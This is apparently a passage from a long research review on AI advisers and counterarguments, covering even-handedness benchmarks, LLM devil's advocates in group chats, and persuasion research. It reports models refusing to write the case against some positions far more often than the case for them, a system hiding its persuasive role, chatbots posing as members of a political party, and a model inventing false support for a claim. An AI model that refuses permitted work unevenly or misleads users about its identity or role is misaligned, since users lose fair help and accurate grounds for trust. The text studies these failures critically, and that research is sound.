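An answer with high coverage can still lack the strongest counterargument, and a missing argument is not always a loss. The debater's list for assisted suicide includes the claims that it is akin to killing and that patients can still get better. It omits the six-month limit and has nothing quite like Velleman's argument, though it does mention people who would benefit from someone else's death. An adviser would get little or no credit for presenting those two missing objections. The list is a reasonable record of familiar arguments, but one debater's summary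 isn't enough to tell which are best.

A tilt is not always unfair either. The list for capital punishment includes opposing claims about whether executions save the state money or waste resources, and about whether they deter crime. If the evidence favors one claim in each pair, a good adviser will emphasize that claim, which produces a tilt. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan say that they measured emphasis, not soundness. They also did not test how salience affects readers, so their results show that models distribute emphasis unevenly, but not that this changes anyone's conclusions.

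### Whether models argue both sides equally well

An adviser might choose a good counterargument but argue it half-heartedly. Anthropic tests for this by asking a model for the same kind of help from opposite political positions, such as a case for Democratic health policy and one for Republican health policy. A grader then checks whether the two answers have similar depth, engagement and evidence. Across 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, the answers were even-handed 97 percent of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 percent for Grok 4, 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 percent for GPT-5 and 66 percent for Llama 4 Maverick.

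Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main grader, and it agreed with GPT-5 on 92 percent of the pairs that both models graded. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85 percent of the time. High agreement between models could mean that they apply the standard consistently or that they share blind spots.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 did well on this test but still tilted in the salience study. The two studies gave the models different instructions, and their results need not conflict. A model can argue competently for whichever side a user requests and still emphasize one side when it has to choose the arguments itself. An adviser that volunteers a counterargument has to choose it well and argue it well. Models may also fail to volunteer one. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views more often than any other model in Anthropic's test, but did so in only 46 percent of its answers.

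Models' cases for and against a position look less even when tested across languages. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write both cases on 14 topics in 16 languages. An AI judge rated 14.5 percent of 12,318 pairs as uneven, and the uneven pairs favored the "pro" side 11.5 times as often as the "con" side. "Pro" means supporting, for example, environmental policies, gender policies or migration. All 11 models did worst on gender, immigration and climate change. They also hedged more when writing the case against a position, and refused to write it almost three times as often as the case for it, though three models produced most of the refusals.

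The judge's standards affect these numbers. When three AI judges graded the same pairs, the share rated even-handed ranged from 86 to 97 percent, though the judges agreed on the direction of the imbalance and where it was concentrated. Amayuelas and colleagues did not check the grades against human ratings. Some of the extra caution may be justified, for example if the easiest case against a climate policy relies on false claims about the climate.

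The same researchers asked the models for neutral passages and measured where each passage fell between that model's own cases for and against. The language of the request explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model did, though this effect may partly depend on how the researchers translated their prompts. But 88 percent of the total variation was between passages on the same topic in the same language, mainly because the requests were worded differently. Someone who wants a fairer answer may therefore gain more from rewording the request than from switching models.

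Developers can train models to treat opposing sides more alike. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) begins with requests to criticize Christianity and Islam. GPT-5.5 wrote a long attack on Christianity but refused to attack Islam as a whole, offering a narrower critique of some laws and movements instead. The researchers measure such differences by scoring whether a model's rhetoric is symmetric and whether its answers are helpful. Both scores are necessary because a model could achieve symmetry by hedging every answer until it is useless, or be helpful in a manipulative way by writing propaganda for anyone who asks.

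Phan and colleagues' training method rewards both symmetry and helpfulness. On the prompts meant to improve symmetry, it multiplies a balance score by a helpfulness score, so an evasive answer scores low even if it is balanced. After training on about 1,000 prompts, Qwen3-14B, a small open model, improved from 21 to 62 percent on symmetry and from 52 to 95 percent on helpfulness. On Anthropic's paired requests, it rose from 82 to 98 percent, higher than any of the leading models they tested. Giving Claude models Anthropic's instructions to be even-handed, without further training, raised symmetry but lowered helpfulness by about as much.

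The balance score depends on two example answers that another AI model wrote for each topic, one leaning left and one leaning right. Training rewards answers that fall halfway between them. If one example is more extreme than the other, the halfway point is biased and the trained model learns that bias.

These tests of even-handedness compare a model's two cases with each other, not with the best case anyone has made for either side. A model that argued both sides equally badly could therefore do well on them and still give users a weak counterargument.

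### Who chooses the counterargument

A designer can give the adviser less say over which counterargument to present, but each way of doing this still involves a judgment that users may not see.

People who hold the opposing view could nominate the strongest argument for it. This protects them from caricature, but a Catholic bishop, a disability-rights campaigner and a hospice doctor might each nominate a different argument against assisted dying. Whoever decides which opponents to ask, and how to combine their answers, strongly influences the result. Opponents may also nominate the argument that rallies their own side instead of the one that gives outsiders the most reason to reconsider.

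Users and critics can check an adviser's past answers against a published criterion, such as "give the objection that would change the recommendation most if it were correct". But someone still has to apply the criterion, and if the adviser does, it judges its own advice when it decides whether the objection to the six-month limit is more damaging than Velleman's. A more mechanical rule, such as covering every argument on a list, still depends on the judgment of whoever wrote the list, but that judgment is harder to see.

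Several selectors could each choose an argument separately, and the adviser could present the one most of them pick. Suppose each of three selectors has a 30 percent chance of overlooking the best objection. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three overlook it is 2.7 percent (0.3³). If they share the same blind spot, the chance stays close to 30 percent. AI models from different companies may have similar blind spots, since all eight models in the salience study leaned the same way and all 11 in the multilingual study favored the "pro" side. People who disagree about assisted dying would probably make better selectors than three models that agree. Still, users can't see how independent the selectors were, and a majority vote may discard an excellent argument that only one selector noticed.

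Users could also choose from a list of objections. The woman whose mother outlived her prognosis might ask to read about medical mistakes, without the adviser guessing what would move her. But the adviser still decides which objections to list and how to describe them. For example, "Some religious people object" is less inviting than "Could this option harm people who never use it?" Users may also pick whichever objection looks easiest to dismiss.

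Combining these procedures would be better. For common moral questions, a designer could collect nominations from several kinds of opponent before the adviser makes any recommendation. Someone who disagrees with the recommendation could then use the published criterion to pick which objection to show first. Users could open the remaining nominations and see who made each one. This is too slow for unusual questions, where the adviser will have to choose alone. It should tell the user that it picked the counterargument itself, and what it meant by "strongest".

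## Using language models as devil's advocates

A devil's advocate is someone asked to argue against the favored option, whatever they believe. Language models can do this cheaply in a group chat or a private conversation, and unlike human advocates, they have no standing among colleagues to lose. But experiments on human groups suggest that playing the role weakens the argument, and even a good counterargument can fail if people think nobody believes it.

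### Sincere and assigned dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes one of these experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and read arguments that seemed to come from three other people but had been written in advance by the researchers. Two of the others favored a low sum, as the participant did. The third agreed with them in some groups and argued for a high sum in others, either from conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were the same whether sincere or assigned.

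Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for their original view and did little to explore others. An objection that people see as an exercise may therefore leave them more settled in the view it was meant to test.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether it helps to know what a devil's advocate really thinks. They compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates: one whose own opinion nobody knew, one who openly held the assigned position and one who openly rejected it. The sincere dissenter did better than all three on the number and quality of solutions people came up with. Even the advocate who held the assigned position was less effective than the sincere dissenter, so announcing the role seems to account for some of the difference.

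Nemeth argues in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that real disagreement stimulates other people's thinking, but you can't argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that a single challenger can free people from the influence of a unanimous majority, even when the challenger is wrong.

Groups tend to seek information that supports the option they already favor. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, a study of 201 employees and managers, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found that groups whose members actually disagreed at the start resisted this tendency better than groups that used a devil's advocate.

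An assigned devil's advocate still seems better than none. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review in which people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people without one. Assigned dissent can also work together with genuine disagreement. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey studied groups that repeatedly decided whether to keep putting money into a losing option. Groups that disagreed from the start and also used a devil's advocate were less inclined to persist.

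### Which of the two a language model resembles

A language model instructed to oppose whatever a group agrees on is an assigned devil's advocate, because it would switch sides if the group did. Whether the model has convictions of its own matters less than what the group believes about it, since Nemeth's participants read the same arguments in both cases and differed only in their beliefs about the speaker.

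Some people discount an objection because it comes from a machine. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), one participant said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." But a model can defend an assigned position for as long as people challenge it, so Nemeth's complaint about people who are only pretending to disagree applies less to models.

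Developers can also make the role less obvious. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) built a system for group discussions and instructed it to sound natural and not to reveal which type of message it was sending. Hiding the role may stop people from dismissing an objection, but it may also lead them to think that the model has weighed the options and prefers the rival one. This makes it a poor choice for a safeguard, because it can increase the influence of a system that is supposed to limit influence.

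An adviser that recommends an option and then argues against it has the opposite problem. The user knows that the adviser rejects what it is saying, as people did with one of Nemeth's less effective advocates. It may be better to report a disagreement that already exists. A designer could put the question to several models separately and, if one rejects the recommendation, report that model's conclusion and its reasons. The adviser could also name the consideration that came closest to changing its recommendation, if there was one. Nemeth's design would be a good way to test these ideas. Researchers could give everyone the same objection, but tell some people that the model was playing a role and others, truthfully, that a model had reached this conclusion by itself.

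### How the systems work

Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues published an early example in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024). Their groups received a recommendation from one AI system, and a language model then objected either to that recommendation or to the majority's opinion. They found some evidence that objecting to the recommendation could help groups rely on AI appropriately, following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Most later systems challenge the people in the conversation instead.

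The system by Córdova and colleagues works in five steps:

1. Watch the conversation. Every ten seconds, the software checks for new messages.
2. Score the options. When it finds a message, GPT-5 rates from 0 to 100 how helpful it would be to summarize the discussion, nudge a quiet member or play devil's advocate. The last score rises when people agree quickly without raising objections. It falls when they already disagree, when they have only just started, or when a devil's advocate has recently spoken.
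3. Decide whether to speak. The software picks the highest score and goes ahead only if it exceeds 70.
4. Write the message. GPT-5 names the group's current favorite, chooses a rival and gives strong reasons for it in at most 75 words, without inventing facts.
5. Check again. If someone has posted in the meantime, the software discards the message and starts over with the updated conversation.

Suppose three people write "A looks best", "agreed" and "fine by me" within a minute. The model might score a devil's advocate objection at 85, a summary at 60 and a nudge at 40, so the group would receive the objection. If one of them had asked about B's record instead, the objection might score only 50, and the model would send nothing.

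*Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a different way to avoid repetition. One part of the system summarizes the majority's view, and another acknowledges that view before gently questioning it. A third detects objections that repeat earlier ones in different words. It converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares two lists by the cosine of the angle between them, which is close to 1 when the messages mean nearly the same thing.

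Their system speaks after about eight human messages, regardless of how the discussion is going, which they acknowledge as a limitation. It can interrupt people who are already arguing, and it can speak too late to help a group that agreed by the fourth message.

A scoring system adapts better, but it lets the model judge when agreement is premature. A model biased against a conclusion could easily rate agreement on it as more premature. Córdova and colleagues reduced this risk by withholding the candidates' ratings from the model, so it had only what people mentioned in the chat. A designer can't do the same for a moral question, because a model trained on thousands of arguments about assisted dying will already favor some of them when it judges whether a family has agreed too quickly.

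### Choosing a professor

Córdova and colleagues tested their system on 414 people in 138 groups of three. Each group had to pick the best of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate had ten ratings, and the instructions defined the best candidate as the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. All three members saw the same four ratings per candidate, and each member also saw two per candidate that the others did not. Candidate A had four exceptional ratings, and the other two had three each. But one member's information favored A, another's favored B and the third's favored C, so the group could reliably identify A only by pooling what they knew.

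Without help, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 percent) voted unanimously for A. When the model posted messages to the whole group, 26 of 46 (56.5 percent) did, and the result was the same when it messaged each member privately. Across both versions, the odds of success were 2.7 times as high with the model as without it (95 percent confidence interval 1.3 to 5.6).

Nobody knows how much of this the devil's advocate contributed, because the same system also posted summaries and nudges. Almost everyone received a summary, while the devil's advocate reached 56 percent of people in the private version and 76 percent in the shared one. The summaries may well have mattered more, because they listed how many exceptional ratings the group had mentioned for each candidate, and counting exceptional ratings was the way to find the right answer.

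Researchers could test how much the devil's advocate contributed to the 24-point improvement by giving some groups the same system without it. If it contributed half, they would need about 270 groups in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting its effect.

The groups with a model also agreed more, which is surprising because the model was designed to disrupt agreement. Adjusted for how much they wrote, they sent almost 60 percent more messages endorsing a choice, and they were much more likely to vote unanimously. A group that split two to one counted as a failure, so part of the improvement may have come from the third member going along with a correct majority.

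These groups also had real disagreement from the start. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) found that, among 135 groups given a similar hiring task, those that began with different favorites solved it more often than those that began in agreement, even if no member had initially favored the best candidate. The model may therefore have amplified an existing dispute. It might be less useful to three friends who already agree, even though they would need a dissenter more.

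Because the model didn't have the right answer, it could argue for B after a group had correctly chosen A. The members had a good way to check its argument, since they could count the ratings again. Córdova and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which a language model led groups to share more information but did not reliably make their decisions more accurate.

People preferred the shared version to the private one, and some disliked that each member was getting different messages. Their objection was reasonable, because an adviser that speaks privately to each member can steer them separately, while everyone can see and challenge what it says to the whole group.

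### A junior against three seniors

A devil's advocate might also help someone who disagrees but is afraid to say so. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 48 people in South Korea, in 12 groups of four. In each group, three "seniors" had reasons to prefer a safe choice and one "junior" had reasons to prefer a bold one. The groups decided whom to promote or which contractor to hire. The seniors would later decide whether the junior deserved a bonus, so disagreeing with them seemed risky.

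Each group made one decision without AI and one in which GPT-4o posted a counterargument after every eight messages. With the counterarguments, average satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89 on a seven-point scale, and satisfaction with the process from 5.10 to 5.55. The juniors gained the most. Psychological safety, the feeling that one can disagree without being punished, rose slightly, as did mental workload, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

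The 2026 experiment by Lee and colleagues had 96 people in 24 groups. Half of the groups received the same kind of counterarguments, and because the juniors' safety scores in these groups are identical to those from 2025, they appear to be the original 12 groups rather than a replication. In the other half, juniors could also send the model private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own opinion. The seniors did not know about this channel. The researchers expected it to make dissent safer, but it did the reverse. The table gives the juniors' average ratings from 1 to 7:

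| | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and private channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The 12 juniors who saw only counterarguments rated their safety a little higher with them (4.08) than without AI (3.67). Safety appears to dip from 4.25 to 4.08 because the first column averages all 24 juniors. The drop with the private channel is much larger and statistically significant, although it also comes from only 12 people.

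Interviews suggest this was because juniors hoped their ideas would get a better hearing if they came from the model, then watched the seniors ignore them. Juniors with the private channel also wrote more and reported more mental demand and time pressure, partly because they had to follow the group while writing to the model. The counterarguments alone did not significantly increase mental demand or time pressure.

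Juniors who saw the counterarguments were happier with the groups' decisions, even though the decisions had hardly changed. Across the experiment, groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80 percent of the time. The tasks had no right answer, so the seniors may have been justified. But if a devil's advocate makes dissenters feel better about losing, a majority can use it to claim to have considered the other side.

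### Opposing chatbots in private conversation

Most people consult an AI adviser alone, so a chatbot that plays devil's advocate argues against the user's own opinion rather than a group's. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people discussed with a chatbot whether economic growth helps protect the environment. The chatbot opposed everything the person argued, supported it, or gave one argument on each side. Everyone then discussed the topic with a member of the research team, who disagreed at first and gradually moved toward a consensus.

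After the conversation, 59 percent of people who talked to the opposing chatbot had changed their stated position, compared with 31 percent for the balanced chatbot and 33 percent for the supportive one. The difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant, but the difference between the opposing and supportive ones (16 of 27 people against 9 of 27) narrowly missed the usual threshold (p ≈ 0.06).

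Oddly, a third of people changed position after talking to a chatbot that agreed with them. The researchers counted any move between "agree", "disagree" and "no clear stance", so some of these people may only have expressed themselves differently the second time. The 59 percent who changed position after talking to the opposing chatbot probably include a similar amount of noise. People also trusted the opposing chatbot less, and afterward expressed agreement with the human partner in 31 percent of exchanges, compared with 49 percent after the supportive chatbot.

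*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 527 American adults. Some defended their own opinion on a political issue against GPT-5.1. Others had to play devil's advocate, arguing against their own opinion while the chatbot defended it. A comparison group of 58 people wrote essays alone, on one side or the other.

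People who defended their own opinion against the chatbot moved further toward the other side than people who defended theirs in an essay (d = 0.43). Their affective polarization, the difference between how people feel about their own side and the other side, also fell more (d = 0.33). The second result is uncertain (p = 0.058), and both depend on the small essay group. The drop in polarization had disappeared two weeks later, although the researchers were then asking about a different issue.

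Making users play devil's advocate against a chatbot worked less well. Their opinions shifted less than those of users who defended their own view, and they reported understanding the other side less well than people who wrote the same kind of essay alone (d = 0.53). Zhu and colleagues suspect that hearing an eloquent chatbot defend users' real opinions discouraged them from reconsidering. If so, an adviser that asks a user to write the best case against their own view should let them finish before replying.

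A chatbot can also change what people think of others without changing their own position. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with GPT-4.1. The chatbot presented itself as a member of the user's party or the other party, and either agreed or disagreed with the user. The researchers used the chatbot that agreed and was from the user's own party as the baseline.

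Affective polarization, which had averaged 47.5 points beforehand, was 5.3 points lower among people whose chatbot belonged to the other party and agreed with them, mainly because they felt warmer toward that party. It was 3.1 points lower among people whose chatbot belonged to their own party and disagreed with them, mainly because they felt colder toward their own side. The groups did not differ significantly in how far people's views on the issue moved. At least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had disappeared. People were also less satisfied with the conversations that defied their expectations.

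The experiment is useful for understanding how party labels affect people, but an adviser shouldn't copy it. A chatbot that poses as a Republican who supports gun control gives the false impression that a real person holds that view. People who then conclude that the parties are closer together may be right, but the chatbot has given them no evidence of how many Republicans agree. An honest adviser could instead cite a survey of what Republicans think.

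The conversational style of the opposition may also matter, but one study of this needs particular care because its 159 "young adults" were characters played by a small language model. *Can AI Make a “Thinking Partner” for Young Adults* (Ekşi, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared three AI partners. One gave the strongest case against the user's position, one asked Socratic questions about the user's reasons, and one provided balanced information. The characters' agreement that individual lifestyle changes matter for the climate fell by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale with the opposing partner, and rose by 1.06 with the Socratic one and 1.37 with the balanced one.

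Ekşi warns that these results do not generalize to people, but they suggest what to look for in a human study. The supposedly neutral partner produced the largest average shift, yet the characters gave all three partners nearly the same high ratings for trust and for letting them think for themselves. If real users also gave similar ratings to partners that influenced them to different degrees, asking them whether they felt free to make up their own minds would be a poor test of influence.

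### Whether a changed opinion is a better one

In the hiring task, anyone could check whether a group had improved its decision, because candidate A had the most exceptional ratings. Opinions about gun laws or about economic growth and the environment can't be checked this way, so researchers need another measure of success, and several have used how much people's views change. Song and colleagues interpret the larger shift after talking to the opposing chatbot as openness to revising one's views. *Beyond argumentation*, which reports two experiments with 5,000 participants, found that Socratic dialogue with an AI made extreme positions on a gun policy more moderate. Hruschka and Appel (2026) also tested whether arguing with a chatbot could make the views of 1,035 Americans less extreme.

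But people may change position only because the chatbot persuaded them. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, the share of people who changed position was 26 percentage points higher with the opposing chatbot than with the supportive one. That difference is an equally good measure of how much people's opinions depended on which chatbot they got.

Suppose 200 people are evenly split on a question, and a chatbot argues against each person's view. If 60 people on each side switch, the split is still even and all 120 switches count as openness, but the chatbot argued for each person's new view only because that person had first said the opposite. If one side had the better arguments, open-minded people should have moved mostly toward it. Researchers could test whether the quality of the arguments matters by giving some users strong objections and others weak ones. If weak objections change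 just as many minds, people are probably yielding to the chatbot and not to its reasons.

All of these chatbots argued against the user, but a safeguard has to argue against the adviser. The two are the same only when the user has accepted the adviser's recommendation. If an adviser recommends surgery and the patient is inclined to refuse, a devil's advocate that opposes the patient will argue for surgery. The patient then hears the adviser's case twice, the second time in what appears to be a test of it. Chiang and colleagues' version, which could object to the AI's recommendation, is a better model for use with an adviser, even though it is the oldest of these systems.

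Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* proposes deliberative polls, in which ordinary people discuss an issue at length, as a yardstick for questions without a right answer. The researchers compared how opinions changed in these polls and after conversations with AI. Opinions tended to shift in the same direction, which the researchers find reassuring. But the shifts can still differ greatly in size. The organizers of a deliberative poll also choose what participants read, so the comparison would not reveal a consideration missing from both the briefing papers and the chatbot's answers.

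In her experiments, Nemeth looked at what people thought of for themselves, which suggests a measure that does not reward shifting their opinions in any direction. After discussing whether to move their father into a care home, for example, a user could list every consideration that now seems relevant, and researchers could count those on either side that neither the adviser nor the devil's advocate had raised. A user who thinks of asking whether their father could try the home for a month has gained something from the conversation, whatever the family decides.

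## Whether showing both sides weakens or strengthens the adviser

An adviser that presents opposing arguments could gain trust by doing so, just as a car dealer who admits that a model uses a lot of fuel may sound more honest about everything else, including the price. If the adviser does gain trust, the safeguard makes people's conclusions depend more on the adviser, even when the counterargument is good.

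For decades, researchers have compared one-sided messages, which leave out opposing arguments, with two-sided messages, which mention them. Most wanted to learn how to persuade people, so they measured how far each kind of message moves people toward the speaker's view. A designer who wants to limit an adviser's influence needs the same measurement to find out which kind moves people less.

### Mentioning an objection or answering it

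The effect depends on whether the speaker answers the opposing arguments. A refutational message answers the ones it mentions, while a non-refutational message only mentions them. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) gives the main results of a 1999 meta-analysis by the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe. Across 42 studies, refutational messages persuaded people slightly more than one-sided ones did (r = 0.08). Across 65 studies, non-refutational messages persuaded them slightly less (r = −0.05). These correlations, where zero would mean no difference, correspond to differences of about 0.16 and −0.10 standard deviations.

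Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990), in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, found the same order across 17 messages. Two-sided messages that refuted the opposing arguments were the most persuasive, followed by one-sided messages, and then by two-sided messages that mentioned the opposing arguments without refuting them.

When O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) analyzed all 107 results together, the average difference between two-sided and one-sided messages was almost exactly zero (r = −0.002), because the two effects cancel out. They estimated that a new experiment could plausibly find anything from −0.28 to 0.27, so a designer can't count on the average result in any particular case.

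Even so, small average differences can matter to the adviser gap. Suppose a one-sided adviser moves its clients 10 points on a 100-point scale, and people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. If O'Keefe's averages held for advisers leaning in either direction, the results would be:

| What the adviser does with opposing arguments | Movement toward its view | Adviser gap |
|---|---|---|
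| Leaves them out | 10 | 20 |
| Mentions them | 7.5 | 15 |
| Mentions and answers them | 14 | 28 |

A rule that only requires the adviser to present opposing views allows what the last two rows describe. An adviser trained to persuade, or to win users' approval, would probably learn to answer every objection it raises.

A good answer to an objection ought to persuade people, so the influence an adviser gains by answering objections is not always a fault. But advisers on opposing sides can answer each other's arguments, and each client hears only their own adviser's answers. The clients' views can then move further apart even if every answer is reasonable.

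O'Keefe also examined how credible people found the speaker. On topics other than advertising, refutational messages increased credibility, while non-refutational ones made no significant difference. In advertisements, mentioning a drawback without refuting it increased credibility but didn't make the advertisement more persuasive. People may expect advertisers to hide drawbacks and be pleasantly surprised when one doesn't. Users who suspect an AI company of having an agenda might react to its adviser the same way. These experiments measured persuasion on the topic of the message, so they wouldn't show whether an adviser that earned trust by conceding small points was more persuasive on a larger question later.

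Moral questions may be an exception to the finding that unanswered objections reduce a speaker's influence. In 2022, the psychologists Mengran Xu and Richard Petty reported that the more people based an opinion on moral conviction, the more acknowledging their side increased the persuasiveness of a message against it. If that holds for AI advisers, conceding a point to someone with firm moral views could make the adviser more persuasive even without a rebuttal.

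### Inoculation

Answering an objection can also affect how people respond when they hear it again elsewhere. In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire compared this to vaccination. He chose beliefs that people had rarely heard anyone question, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. Some participants read arguments for the belief, and others read brief objections to it with rebuttals. When they later read a full attack on the belief, those who had seen the rebuttals held on to it better, even against objections that the rebuttals had not covered. A 2010 meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains found that people inoculated this way resisted later persuasion by 0.43 standard deviations more than people given no preparation.

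An inoculating message typically warns people that an attack is coming and then rebuts a weakened version of it. Research on misinformation suggests that the rebuttal matters more than the warning. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, pooled 65 attempts to correct false beliefs and found that rebuttals (r = 0.38) worked better than forewarnings (r = 0.16). However, correcting a false belief differs from protecting an opinion, and the corrections worked much less well on real misinformation (r = 0.14) than on misinformation invented by researchers (r = 0.48).

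An adviser could follow a rule to present opposing views and still inoculate its users against them. Suppose someone asks whether it is wrong to eat meat, and the adviser thinks it is. It writes: "Some people say that farm animals benefit, because they would never have lived if nobody ate them. But a hen that spends her life in a crowded cage would be better off not existing." People do make this argument, and the reply is fair, though limited.

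A month later, a friend who farms makes the stronger version of the argument. Her sheep live well on open pasture and would never have lived at all if nobody ate lamb. The adviser's reply about caged hens doesn't apply to these sheep, but the user recognizes the argument as one they have already rejected. After hearing the weak version, the user may also have concluded that no better one exists.

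Measuring people's views right after the advice would miss this. Suppose two advisers with opposite leanings produce a gap of 20 points, and all their clients then read the best case for each side. Among clients who had heard no opposing argument, this reading might shrink the gap to 8 points. Among those who had heard a weak opposing argument and a rebuttal, it might shrink only to 16. (These figures are invented, but a designer could run the test.)

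Inoculation is useful when the claim is settled. A parent who has heard why the measles vaccine doesn't cause autism is better prepared for the next person who says it does. When a value is disputed, the adviser should answer the strongest version of the objection and say what its answer leaves open. In this case it could add, "This doesn't settle the question for animals that live well."

### When a model argues both sides of a claim

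Contrastive explanations go further in showing both sides, because the AI system argues for and against a claim without giving a verdict. Si, Goyal and colleagues tested them in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), with 80 online workers in five groups. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them true, that other people had written to be hard to check.

One group had no help, and another read ten relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia. A third read a single explanation from ChatGPT, which said whether the claim was true and why. A fourth read ChatGPT's case for the claim beside its case against it. The last group had both the Wikipedia paragraphs and the single explanation. The table shows how often people judged claims correctly, depending on whether the single explanation gave the right verdict on that claim:

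| What people saw | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% | 12 points |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 25 points |
| Single explanation | 87% | 35% | 52 points |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | 17 points |
| Paragraphs and single explanation | 87% | 43% | 44 points |

The last column roughly measures how much people's answers depended on ChatGPT's verdict. Some difference would exist anyway, because the claims that ChatGPT got wrong were also harder for people who had no help. The single explanation raised the difference by 40 points, while the explanations for both sides raised it by only 5. The two-sided version greatly reduced dependence, but it also removed the verdict, so we can't tell from the experiment which change was responsible.

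Reading both sides made people less dependent on ChatGPT but did not make their answers more accurate. ChatGPT's verdict was right on 78 percent of the claims, so people who read both sides were right about 69 percent of the time overall (0.78 × 73 + 0.22 × 56), compared with 74 percent for those who read the single explanation. If the percentages in the table stayed the same, arguing both sides would produce more right answers only when the single verdict was wrong on more than 40 percent of claims. The model in this experiment dates from 2023, and current ones make far fewer errors on questions like these. When an adviser can check a fact, it is usually better to give the answer. This argument against showing both sides doesn't apply to disputed values, because they have no verdict that everyone can check.

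People who saw both explanations often chose the side that ChatGPT had argued better. In about 42 percent of the reasons they gave, they compared the strength of the two explanations. In another 27 percent, they mentioned that both explanations reached the same answer, which happened when ChatGPT failed to argue for the wrong side. At other times, ChatGPT invented support for the wrong side. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. He ranked fifth, but ChatGPT's explanation supporting the claim repeated that he was third, and some people believed it. An adviser that gives no verdict can therefore still influence people by arguing one side better than the other.

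### Evidence without a recommendation

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a broader version of this idea in 2023 and called it evaluative AI. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts it with the usual approach, "recommend and defend", in which a system gives an answer and explains why it is correct. An evaluative system for skin disease would rule out unlikely conditions, list the plausible ones, such as melanoma, another skin cancer and a form of sun damage, and give the evidence for and against each. The doctor would then make the diagnosis.

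Two experiments gave conflicting results on whether showing both sides helps. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people decided whether a house's price was low, medium or high. Those who received evidence without a recommendation made better decisions than those who received recommendations, and took no longer.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, gave 375 people in Germany a different task. They read 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the chance that each earned more than the median income. Kornowicz scored the estimates by their average squared error, so lower scores are better and always answering 50 percent would score 0.25. People with no AI scored 0.200, those who saw only a recommendation 0.173, and those who saw only the evidence 0.185. Those who had to click to see the evidence, as Miller proposed, scored 0.230. None of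 these differences was statistically significant.

Only 63 percent of the people in the evaluative group opened the evidence on both sides every time. When Kornowicz asked everyone how they had decided, people without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the person they were judging. Those who had seen only a recommendation mentioned 2.0, and the evaluative group mentioned 1.6. Some may have described the AI instead, but withholding the recommendation did not noticeably encourage people to think for themselves.

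The evidence may also have revealed the recommendation. It came from the same statistical model and appeared as bars on either side, so a user could guess the model's conclusion from their lengths. In the medical example, the system still selects which conditions to rule out, and a doctor may never consider one that is missing from the list.

Persuaders usually lose some influence when they leave out a recommendation. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* describes another review of 17 studies, in which messages that stated their conclusion were more persuasive than those that left it unstated (r ≈ 0.10). But an adviser that has already reached a conclusion should probably state it, because it can still favor that conclusion when selecting evidence, and users who don't know the conclusion have less reason to look for a slant. Withholding a recommendation makes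 more sense when the adviser gathers the evidence before forming one.

### Neutral tone and balanced content

An answer can sound neutral while taking a side, and this may make it more persuasive. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 Americans to rate factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI-written answer about each one. Some answers hedged ("I'm not sure"), some were assertive ("undoubtedly"), and the rest, which the researchers call neutral, did neither. Every answer, including the neutral ones, supported or opposed the statement.

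They measured how far people moved toward the AI's side:

belief shift = a × (rating after − rating before)

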